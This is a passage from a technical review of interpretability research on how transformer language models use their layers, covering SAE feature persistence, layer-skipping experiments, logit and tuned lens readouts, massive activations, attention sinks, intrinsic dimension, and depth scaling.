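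The SAE may make features look shorter-lived than they are. It keeps only the strongest features at each layer, so a feature that ranks 30th at one layer and 35th at the next can count as gone even if its strength has hardly changed. The result also depends on the measure used. With larger dictionaries, the pooled variance rose, but the average number of layers at which a feature was active fell. Lawson and colleagues also considered whether the dictionary contains a separate copy of each feature for each layer. They found few pairs of nearly parallel directions, which makes this unlikely unless the copies point in quite different directions.

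### Why aligning the layers did not help

A feature's direction could rotate from layer to layer, so that a fixed dictionary entry no longer matches it. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, which learns a linear map plus a constant from each layer's hidden states to those of the last layer. They applied this map to the hidden states before the SAE and inverted it after the SAE.

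Within a token, the features' activity then spread over slightly more layers, but the overall pattern remained. Across many tokens, the spread shrank, and a single feature's pooled variance fell to about 37% to 41% of the total. This fall accounts for part of the apparent increase within a token, because the within-token spread is measured as a fraction of the pooled variance.

Lawson and colleagues had expected a larger effect. One likely reason it was small is that the lens applies the same map to every token at a given layer, so it can correct only a change of coordinates that all tokens share. It can't restore a feature that a layer has removed at one token but kept at another, as layer correction might do. There may also be little shared rotation to correct, as Jiang and colleagues found in a small image transformer. Finally, the lens learns to reproduce the model's final predictions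 from each layer's state, and a map can do this well without aligning features that have little influence on the next token.

### Training only on what is new

A 2026 method separates the predictable part of a hidden state before any SAE sees it. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, fitted a linear map from an earlier layer to a later one and trained the later layer's SAE only on the remainder:

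```
prediction = A · h_earlier + c
remainder  = h_later − prediction
```

To reconstruct the full state, they apply the map to the reconstructed earlier state and add the SAE's estimate of the remainder. They use layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and layers spaced 4, 6 or 8 apart in Gemma 2 9B.

The linear maps explained much of the variance in the later states. The new SAEs also had less redundant dictionaries than ordinary ones. In Pythia, they reconstructed 78% to 86% of the variance in the full states, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary SAEs. Even so, the new SAEs harmed the model's predictions less than ordinary ones when Poduval and colleagues replaced the hidden states at all the chosen layers with reconstructions made from the original states. In a second test, they replaced the states one after another in a single run, so that errors could build up. In Gemma, this increased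 prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better in the second test when each SAE could use only a few features per token.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the new method's reconstruction of a late layer also uses the features of all the earlier chosen layers. In most tests, the new features were more useful for reading out properties of the text, but in Pythia they were usually worse for removing a misleading association without damaging useful information.

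The results support the idea that ordinary SAEs at different layers relearn much of the same content. But a linear map can predict a later layer's features from an earlier layer's even when the earlier features don't survive. For example, if a layer turned every "Ireland" feature into a "Dublin" feature of proportional strength, a linear map could predict the "Dublin" feature perfectly, although the "Ireland" feature would be gone.

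### Two SAEs can disagree about the same layer

SAEs trained on the same layer and the same data learn partly different features if their random starting weights differ. This is a problem for every count of vanished features, because a feature found in one layer may lack a match in another for reasons unrelated to what the model did between them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how much SAEs trained on the same layer disagree. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as found again in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. A study that matched features across layers at the same threshold would therefore report that about a quarter of them had vanished, even if the next layer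 did nothing.

The average combines features that reappear nearly every time with others that almost never do. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Their comparison of models and layers gave these shares for dictionaries of the same size:

| Model and layer | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 22% |
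| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 0.5% |

In both models, the unstable share is highest in the earliest layer listed. This could explain some of the uncertainty that Laptev and colleagues found in layers 0 to 5 of Gemma, and some of the poor early matches in Balagansky and colleagues' study. More training did not remove the problem in GPT-2, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even when the SAEs were trained on 10 billion tokens.

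The baseline also depends on the type of SAE, so a cross-layer study needs a baseline from the type it uses. Researchers disagree about which type is most consistent. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, favour TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active. When they paired the features of two such SAEs one to one, the average cosine was about 0.80. They contrast this with earlier work on standard SAEs, where the overlap between runs was sometimes as low as 30%. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite ranking in GPT-2, where about 81% of features were stable in a standard SAE and 52% in a TopK SAE with a similar number of active features. However, the standard SAE reconstructed the hidden states less well.

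Unstable features are not necessarily noise, because together they span much the same part of the space in every run, even though they rarely reappear individually. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the plane but described it with different directions each time. If this also happens between layers, the next layer's SAE could contain no match for any individual feature in such a region, even though the information is still there.

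Consistent with this, stable features in GPT-2 were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. A missing match is therefore better evidence of a real change when the feature is stable. For unstable features, comparing the regions they span would make more sense. One could estimate the overall survival rate by dividing the share of features matched in the next layer by the share matched in a second SAE of the same layer.

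The change after layer 0 is probably too large for random starting weights to explain. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used a lenient threshold, counting a feature as lost only if no direction in the next layer had a cosine of at least 0.3 with it:

| Step | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to layer 1 | 87% lost | 83% lost |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 16% lost | 52% lost |
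| Later steps | 30–40% lost | Under 5% lost |

The paper attributes the early loss to features that represent individual tokens before attention adds context. Detokenization could also contribute. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports a similar loss in an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity, where 98% of the features at layer 0 appeared in at most three layers.

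The choice of criterion matters more in the later layers. Balcells and colleagues' strict test, based on activity, suggests that 80% of features in GPT-2's later layers change from one layer to the next. The lenient test, based on direction, counts about half that share as lost. The two counts could both be right, because a direction can persist while the tokens at which its feature is active change. But without a same-layer baseline for each threshold, neither count can establish what share of features the model itself removes.

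## What changes around the middle of the network, and how sharp is it?

Around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, residual cosine similarity turns from negative to positive and the layers' relative contributions shrink. The layers could still be doing the same kind of work before and after these geometric changes. To find out, Csordás and colleagues intervened in the model while it processed maths problems and checked which layers depend on which.

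### Skipping a layer

They first ran a prompt normally and recorded what every layer wrote. They then ran it again without one layer, *s*, so that the next layer received the hidden state from before layer *s*. For every later layer *l*, they compared its contribution *c* in the normal run with its contribution *c′* in the altered run:

```
effect of s on l = | c_l − c′_l | / | c_l |
```

The effect is 0 if the later layer writes the same vector as before, and 1 if the difference is as long as the original vector. The study kept the largest value across all tokens and prompts, since some layers might matter only rarely. It also measured how far the output probabilities moved.

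Layers in the first half strongly affected what later layers wrote to the residual stream, while layers in the second half had only a weak effect. But skipping a late layer changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. These results are compatible because the residual stream carries a layer's contribution to the output matrix whether or not any later layer uses it.

A second version of the test measures only a layer's effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues picked a random position in the text, skipped layer *s* only at tokens up to that position, and measured the effect at the tokens after it. The change can reach those later tokens only through attention in layers above *s*. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on the computation at future tokens, apart from a few near the top. Second-half layers also affected future predictions much less than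 first-half layers did.

Part of this decline is unavoidable, since the last layer has no attention above it and can't affect future tokens. But halfway up an 80-layer model, 40 attention sublayers remain, so the architecture doesn't explain why the effect fades so early. Late layers also add less relative to the stream, so skipping one is a milder intervention. That may account for some of their weak effect on later layers, but skipping one still changes the current prediction a great deal. Removing vectors of equal relative length at every depth would show how much of the contrast is due to size.

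These tests used fixed text, so they leave out one way that late layers affect computation at later tokens. When a model writes its own text, its late layers help choose each token, which the model then reads as input.

The 8B and 405B Llama models gave the same result. In an instruction-tuned version of the 70B model, all layers mattered somewhat more for future predictions, but the contrast between the halves remained. The effect was weaker in the Qwen 3 models. The 32B version differed from the others in that its early layers hardly used what had been computed at earlier tokens. Information started to move between tokens at around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer seemed to collect most of it. The most striking change around the middle of that model is therefore that it starts to integrate information across tokens, although its late layers also have little effect on future predictions.

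### Replacing a token's state

Another intervention, residual replacement (which the paper calls "residual erasure"), tests how far into the network the model still needs a given token. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's hidden state after one layer with the average state for that layer, computed over many texts and positions. They did not replace the other tokens' states. They then recorded the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens.

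The intervention only stops later layers from reading the original state, because attention in earlier layers has already read it. A token that no longer affects the output may still carry all its information, because other positions may already have copied the relevant parts.

On an arithmetic question, every token mattered about equally until the middle of the Llama models, and then hardly at all. On a question that required combining two facts, the boundary was less clear, but there was again little sign that the second half drew useful information from the prompt. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates each state's influence from the slope of the output, gave similar results. Qwen 3 models used the tokens for more layers than Llama did. Hu and colleagues found a marked decline in the second half of their Qwen 2.5 models too, at a similar relative depth in each size.

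### Reading the prediction before the last layer

If late layers mostly serve the current prediction, intermediate states should come to resemble the final prediction in the second half of the network. Csordás and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which gives token probabilities at each layer. They compared these with the model's final probabilities using the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. They also counted how many of the five most likely tokens the two distributions shared.

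The KL divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise at about the depth where the cosine changes sign, the contributions shrink and the influence on future tokens fades. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers information and may build on its own results, while the second half refines the next-token probabilities.

The logit lens could miss a prediction that earlier layers represent in another form. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) partly avoided this problem by using the tuned lens, which has a learned map for each layer, on GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B.

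On multiple-choice questions, the models first moved the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers. They then chose one. To check this without the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state from which a model was about to answer "positive" or "negative" to a sentiment question and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when the state was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at a late one. The switch came at about the depth where the lens first showed all the permitted answers at the top.

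This supports the idea that a model first gathers the necessary information from the prompt, since later layers no longer replaced the wrong set of answers with the right one. But "refining" can understate what the later layers do. On the A-to-D questions, the leading answer kept changing in those layers, so they still determined which answer the model would give.

### Do the measures change at the same depth?

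In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues saw several measures change together, but they located the changes by looking at the curves. Hu and colleagues used fixed rules instead. They recorded the layer at which the averaged cosine turns positive, the layer at which the KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and the layer at which the average overlap in the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. These are some of their results on GSM8K, as shares of total depth:

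| Model | Cosine turns positive | KL below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61% | 7% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73% | 91% | 94% |

In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, the cosine changes sign two to 17 layers before the KL divergence reaches its halfway point. Nearly all the cosine results lie between 56% and 75% of depth, while all the logit-lens results lie between 75% and 97%, apart from the one value of 7%.

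The 7% on GSM8K is almost certainly an artifact of the rule rather than a real transition in the second layer, since the same model reaches the halfway point at 75% on HellaSwag and 89% on AIME24. One unusually high value at the start could produce it by raising the maximum so much that the next layer falls below half of it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

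The other gaps don't necessarily contradict what Csordás and colleagues saw. Suppose the KL divergence stays at its maximum until 60% of depth and then falls in a straight line to zero at the last layer. The change starts at 60%, but the rule puts it elsewhere:

| Threshold | Depth at which KL crosses it |
|---|---|
| 90% of maximum | 64% |
| 50% of maximum | 80% |
| 10% of maximum | 96% |

A curve like this could begin to fall exactly where the cosine changes sign and still have a transition depth of 80%. Csordás and colleagues describe where the logit-lens curves start to move, while Hu and colleagues measure where they have moved a certain distance. Reporting the start and end of each change would make the two results comparable.

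Such a range would also indicate how sharp a change is, which a single crossing point can't. A cosine that rises from −0.01 to +0.01 over ten layers can have the same crossing point as one that jumps from −0.2 to +0.2 in one layer.

### How averaging alters the shape

Combining many tokens can hide how abruptly each one changes. If 20 tokens each switch abruptly from one mode to another, the first at layer 40, the next at layer 41 and so on up to layer 59, their average changes gradually over 20 layers.

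Taking the maximum has the opposite effect. If a layer counts as important when at least one of the 20 tokens still depends on it, the score stays high until layer 59 and then drops all at once. Csordás and colleagues took the maximum over tokens and prompts in their skipping experiments, so the sharp boundary they found may partly reflect the depth at which the last token stopped depending on further layers.

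Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that punctuation and function words such as "the" reached the top of the ranking in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. In factual answers of several tokens, the first token took more layers to reach the top than the later ones. An average logit-lens curve therefore depends on the mix of tokens in the text, which may be one reason the transition depth varies between datasets.

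If a few extreme tokens change abruptly, they can also make the average change look sharper than the change in most tokens. This matters most for measures that give long vectors extra weight, including those used to show some other well-known changes in the middle layers.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations, the extreme values at the first token and a few others, occupy the middle of the network but begin much earlier. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, located the layers that add and remove them:

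| Model | Layers | Added in layer | Removed in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

They appear between 6% and 19% of the way through these models and begin to disappear only in roughly the last 6%, so none of the changes in the table happen near the middle.

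The onset is extremely sharp. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* traces it to the MLP of one layer, where the first token's values grow several hundredfold. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain how an MLP can do this. For the affected coordinates, its output is approximately

```
output ≈ λ · (s · x)²
```

where *x* is the normalised hidden state, *s* is a particular direction and λ is a very large number. The output explodes only if *x* points along *s*. The first token reliably does, because it can attend only to itself, and attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

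Massive activations usually come with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested whether the activations cause the sinks. When they removed the first layer's MLP output at the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation no longer formed, and the share of attention heads with a sink at that token fell from 85–100% to zero.

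Models can still learn to form sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing only the normalisation. Perplexity in the table below measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Normalisation | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 3,818 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Sublayer outputs normalised as well | 520 | 45% | 9.8 |
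| The same, but inputs normalised only for attention's queries and keys | 92 | 42% | 10.0 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately | 153 | 61% | 10.0 |

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) describes another change to the model that greatly reduces massive activations but keeps the sinks. These results are compatible with the removal experiment. In a standard model, the sinks depend on massive activations, so removing the activations removes the sinks, but a model trained under other conditions can form sinks without relying on them. Even in standard models, the sink can appear first. In Qwen3-4B, a sink is already visible in the layer where the massive activation forms, and attention in that layer runs before the MLP that produces the activation.

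### The compression valley

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues link both phenomena to a third, the compression valley, which is a deep fall in the entropy of the hidden states in the middle layers. To compute this entropy, they put the hidden states of all tokens in one text into the rows of a matrix. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the total squared length that lie along the matrix's main perpendicular directions, the entropy is

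```
H = − ( p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )
```

It is high if the states spread over many directions, and zero if they all lie along one line.

A single long state is enough to bring the entropy close to zero. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's state and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest share is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*), whatever directions the other states point in. With the lengths from the earlier CKA example, 3,000 for the first state and 30 for each of 999 others, this bound is 91%, so the entropy can't exceed 14% of its maximum.

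The valley therefore need not mean that the model compresses its representations of the other tokens. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activation in Llama 3 8B, normalised entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations form in more than one stage, and the researchers had to block every stage to remove the valley. They also mention exceptions in which the entropy recovered but sinks remained. Recomputing the entropy without the first token would be a simple way to measure how much compression remains in an unaltered model.

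Across their models, the first token's length usually jumps in layers 0 to 5, and entropy falls at the same time. They divide the network into mixing (the first 20% of depth), compression (20% to 85%) and refinement (the rest), and they take the turn found by Csordás and colleagues as independent support for this division. But that turn falls inside their compression phase, not at its edge, and they say that this later part of the phase has no clear boundary in the massive activations.

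One of their observations does coincide with the mid-network transition. The average length of the *other* tokens' states starts to rise at 40% to 60% of depth. This may be an effect of the cosine's change of sign rather than a separate change. In the earlier example, a layer with a relative contribution of 0.3 and a cosine of −0.1 increased the stream's squared length by 3%. If the relative contribution halves to 0.15 but the cosine rises to +0.1, the increase is about 5%.

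Measuring residual cosine similarity in a model without massive activations would show whether the turn depends on them, but no published experiment seems to have done this. There is little reason to expect that it does, since massive activations stay almost constant through the layers where the turn happens.

### The peak in intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension does peak in the middle layers of many models. It is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points locally. A sheet of paper crumpled into a ball, for example, still has an intrinsic dimension of two. One common estimate uses only each point's distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours:

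```
dimension ≈ 1 / average of log( r₂ / r₁ )
```

In many dimensions, the second neighbour is barely further away than the first. An average logarithm of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied a generalised version of this estimate to the last-token states of 20-token texts in five 32-layer models. In four of them, the dimension rose from about layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lay between layers 17 and 23. The estimated dimensions were only in the tens, although the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates.

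The peak in dimension was absent in untrained models, and on shuffled text the dimension stayed low in every layer. Texts that were close together at the peak had been far apart in the first layer. Probes for grammar and meaning began to do well at about the same depth as the peak. Cheng and colleagues think the peak marks the first full abstract representation of the text.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) also reports a "hunchback-like" peak in the middle layers of many open models. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) describes the peak as the boundary between abstraction and next-token prediction. It reports that the transition is sharp in most models but more gradual in Pythia.

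*Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement in six models and then compared sentences with different structures. Representations of nested clauses ("babbling that the politicians are doubting that…") had a higher dimension than those of the same clauses joined by "and", but in most models only from around the peak onwards. Between sentences with a clause in the middle and sentences with one at the end, the difference appeared before the peak and then vanished or reversed. The layers around the peak therefore don't mark a single change that affects every kind of sentence in the same way.

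The same middle layers have both a very low entropy and a high dimension. These results are compatible because the two measures are computed from different vectors. The entropy compares the tokens within one text and depends heavily on the first token, while the dimension compares the last tokens of thousands of texts and depends on their nearest neighbours.

The name has a more serious problem. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that a layer can't raise the true dimension if it is Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. They argue that nearly all network layers meet this condition. But the estimates rise in the early layers, including in their own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so the estimates can't be tracking the true dimension,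 even with a constant bias. The peak is still a repeatable pattern in the distances between neighbours, but how it relates to the number of independent features is unclear.

### Is it a phase transition?

Csordás and colleagues call the change in the middle of the network a phase transition, and several other papers use the term for the changes they report. A single transition should produce these changes at similar depths. In Qwen2.5 14B, massive activations appear at 10% of depth, the cosine turns positive at 58% to 65%, the KL divergence falls below half its maximum at 85% to 90%, and the massive activations start to disappear at 94%. In the models Cheng and colleagues studied, the peak in intrinsic dimension typically runs from about 20% to 60% of depth. The measures that Csordás and colleagues saw change together in Llama may belong to one event, but the other changes mostly occur at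 different depths.

In physics, a phase transition requires more than a steep curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one regime and large in the other, and a change that becomes sharper as the system grows. For example, water in a small droplet has no perfectly sharp freezing point, and the change becomes perfectly sharp only in the limit of a very large volume.

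For a change across depth, the natural measure of size is the number of layers. The three Llama 3.1 models could distinguish two possibilities:

| Width of the change | 8B (32 layers) | 70B (80 layers) | 405B (126 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 layers | 13% of depth | 5% | 3% |
| Always 10% of depth | 3 layers | 8 layers | 13 layers |

In the first row, the change takes up a smaller fraction of the network as models grow, as expected of a phase transition. In the second, the change is just as gradual in a larger model but spreads over more layers. Csordás et al. and Hu et al. report where the change happens, but not how wide it is in models of different sizes.

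The available evidence somewhat favours stretching, in which the transition takes more layers in a deeper model. Hu and colleagues found the sign change at similar relative depths in models with 28 to 64 layers. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between the layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B, layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one, its transition should be stretched too. But they compared only one pair of models, and a broad match between layers could miss a change that happens within a few layers.

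Researchers have made a stronger case for a phase transition in grokking, where a network's test accuracy jumps long after it has memorised its training examples. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) varied the size of an arithmetic task and found that the results did not fit a smooth change. It applies the term "phase transition" only to one family of transformers on that task. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) offers, as a hypothesis, a formula for how a transition across depth should sharpen with model size.

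"Phase transition" is so far only a metaphor for the mid-network change. Massive activations appear much more abruptly, but they come from unusual weights in one or two layers and affect only a few tokens, so their onset isn't a phase transition in the physical sense either. To test whether the mid-network change is one, researchers could use the influence on future tokens as the order parameter. They would measure it separately for each token in all three Llama models, record the layers where it starts and stops falling, and check whether that interval takes up a smaller share of the network in models with more layers.

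## Why do later layers change the representation less?

Part of the answer is simple addition. A pre-norm layer reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so the length of its output doesn't depend on how long the stream has become. The stream itself keeps growing. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there, and that the embedding is short enough to ignore. After *k* layers:

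```
squared length of the stream            = k
relative size of the next contribution  = 1 / √k
angle by which it turns the stream      = arctan( 1 / √k )
```

The fifth layer turns the residual stream by 27 degrees, the 41st by 9 degrees and the 80th by 6 degrees, although they all add vectors of the same length.

This predicts that relative contribution declines gradually, and fastest at the start. It halves between the second layer and the fifth, but falls by only about 1% per layer around the middle of an 80-layer model. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, relative contribution is fairly steady through the first half and then drops sharply. For layers writing at right angles to the stream to keep a relative contribution of 0.3, their vectors must become about 5.6 times as long after 40 layers. Llama's layers therefore largely compensate for the growth of the stream only in the first half of the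 model.

### The sign of the cosine matters too

Real contributions are not exactly at right angles to the stream. If each has length 1 and the same residual cosine similarity *t*, the squared length of the stream grows by 1 + 2*t*|*h*| per layer. The relative size of the next contribution is then:

| Residual cosine similarity | After 10 layers | After 40 layers | After 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
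| −0.1 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| +0.1 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

At −0.1, the stream stops growing once its length reaches 5, so relative contribution levels off at 0.2. At +0.1, the stream keeps growing and relative contribution keeps falling. The change of sign in the middle of the network should therefore lower relative contribution by itself. In this example, switching from −0.1 to +0.1 after layer 40 lowers it from 0.25 to 0.17 over the next ten layers.

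Accumulation alone would still produce a gradual decline rather than a sudden drop. A layer with a relative contribution of 0.3 can lengthen the residual stream by at most 30%, and by only 4% if its output is at right angles to the stream. If relative contribution halves within a layer or two, most of the change must come from the layers writing shorter vectors, which accumulation doesn't explain.

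### Weight decay

Late layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues suggest that weight decay discourages this. Most training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step unless the gradient of the training loss offsets it. In a simple MLP with two weight matrices, an output 5.6 times as long requires both matrices to be about 2.4 times as large.

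Layers can counteract this by producing larger outputs. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also derives the square-root growth, and points out that a layer would need an output of about √*L* to overwrite a stream built from *L* unit contributions. It attributes the growing outputs seen in practice to the learned scale factors in each layer's normalisation, which a model can enlarge when regularisation limits the weights.

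Weight decay also applies in the first half of the network, where the vectors that Llama's layers add do get longer with depth, so a fuller explanation would have to include what the layers do. If late layers mainly adjust the current prediction, as the layer-skipping experiments suggest, adding longer vectors may reduce the loss too little to offset the penalty on larger weights. Csordás and colleagues did not test how much weight decay matters by training models with different amounts of it.

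### The "curse of depth"

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, blame the position of the normalisation for the weakness of late layers. Their argument concerns the Jacobian, here of the whole stream after a sublayer *f* and not just of what the sublayer adds:

```
Jacobian = I + (slope of f) · (slope of the normalisation)
```

The identity matrix *I* comes from the residual connection, which passes the input on unchanged. The slope of the normalisation is inversely proportional to the length of the residual stream vector, because the same small change turns a long vector less than a short one. As the vector grows, the second term shrinks, and the layer comes closer to passing on changes in its input without responding to them. In Llama 2 7B, the Jacobians of deep layers look increasingly like the identity.

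However, a layer can change hidden states a lot and still have a Jacobian that is exactly the identity, for example by adding the same large vector to each one.

The theory's assumptions also allow the variance of the stream to grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially with depth, and Sun and colleagues regard the exponential case as the harmful one. But if each layer's contribution has unit length, the stream can't be longer than *k* after *k* layers, so its variance can't grow faster than *k*². Exponential growth therefore requires the contributions to grow exponentially too. The slope of *f* may then grow along with the stream and offset the weaker slope of the normalisation. The outcome depends on the ratio of the slope of *f* to the length of the stream, which rapid growth of the stream doesn't determine.

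Sun and colleagues provide better evidence from a training experiment. They trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalised. One was pre-norm and the other was post-norm, meaning that it normalised the sum after each addition, which returned the stream to a standard length. In the pre-norm model, angular distance between layers shrank with depth, and removing almost any single layer after the first did little harm. In the post-norm model, the early layers were similar and could be removed with little harm, while the deep layers were more distinct.

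The position of the normalisation can therefore reverse how the amount of change varies with depth. If the stream and the layers' contributions each kept a constant length across depth, every layer would turn the representation by the same amount. The turns are instead larger near the end, so post-norm training must also change what the layers learn to add to the stream.

Sun and colleagues measured angular distance in larger pre-norm models on 256,000 tokens of web text. It fell below 0.2 after layer 18 in DeepSeek-7B, and nearly half the layers of Qwen3-8B were within 0.2 of the preceding layer. This is a loose threshold for similarity, since a distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, more than the 26 degrees typical of a middle layer in Pythia-410m. In Llama 2 13B, the distance approached zero across the last third of the network. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports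 that, among models of the same width, those with more layers had higher variance at the last layer and made poorer use of their layers.

### Do similar layers average out their errors?

The explanations so far compare early and late layers of one model. Liu and colleagues compared models of different depths, to find out what additional layers do. They considered three possibilities:

- Each layer builds a more abstract representation from the previous one, so a deeper model adds new stages.
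- The layers are small steps along a smooth path, and a deeper model takes smaller steps.
- Many layers make similar, imperfect attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

In Pythia models, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by large angles regardless of the model's depth. The middle layers turned it by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. This is evidence against the idea that deeper models add new stages in most of the network, because adding stages should leave the existing ones mostly unchanged.

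The inverse law also differs from what accumulation predicts. If all contributions were equally long and at right angles to each other, the average turn would be the mean of 1/√*k* over *L* layers, or about 2/√*L*. Doubling the depth would then reduce the average turn by 29%, whereas under the inverse law it halves. Layers in deeper models must therefore write shorter vectors relative to the stream than accumulation alone would produce.

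To distinguish smooth steps from averaging, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between successive layers' contributions. Small steps along a smooth path should point in nearly the same direction, but the angles were large, so the contributions were only weakly correlated.

The two possibilities also make different predictions about loss, the average error in predicting the next token. Suppose that each of ℓ layers supplies 1/ℓ of the transformation, with an independent error in its share:

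```
error of one layer       ∝  1/ℓ
error of the whole sum   ∝  √ℓ · 1/ℓ  =  1/√ℓ
excess loss              ∝  (1/√ℓ)²   =  1/ℓ
```

The last line holds because loss rises with the square of the error near its minimum. If the steps are smooth, each layer's error is proportional to 1/ℓ², like the gap between a curve and a short straight segment, so the same calculation gives an excess loss proportional to 1/ℓ³.

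Liu and colleagues fitted the losses of the Chinchilla models, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, with a separate term for each cause:

```
loss = a / width^α + b / depth^β + c / data^γ + constant
```

They left out the 40 models with the highest losses, which did not follow the same trend, and used the other 203. The depth exponent β was 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they excluded the first and last layers. Both are close to 1 and far from 3. Repeatedly resampling the data gave an exponent of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first error range is 15 times as large as this one, so it's unclear how precisely the data determine the exponent.

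Experiments with small artificial networks supported the distinction. Liu and colleagues trained "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a random 128-layer "teacher". When every layer of the teacher had its own random weights, the exponent was about 1, the students' turns were inversely proportional to depth, and successive contributions were nearly at right angles, as in the language models. When all the teacher's layers shared the same weights, which makes its path smooth, the exponent started near 1 and rose to 3 during training. It stayed near 1 for longer when the teacher's predictions were very confident. An exponent of 1 could therefore also come from smooth steps in a model that has not finished training, although the weak correlation between contributions is evidence against this.

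Averaging requires the contributions to share a component, but this component can be small. If every pair of 24 equally long contributions has a cosine similarity of only 0.05, the shared component makes up more than half of the squared length of their sum.

Layer correction is harder to reconcile with this account. In most of the model families that Patrawala and colleagues studied, neighbouring contributions have an average cosine of about −0.2, which independent errors would not produce. The next layer may be actively removing errors instead of adding an independent attempt. If all other pairs of errors were unrelated, the negative cosine would lower the squared error of the sum by about 40% at any depth. The loss would still be inversely proportional to depth, so the exponent can't be used to tell active correction from passive averaging.

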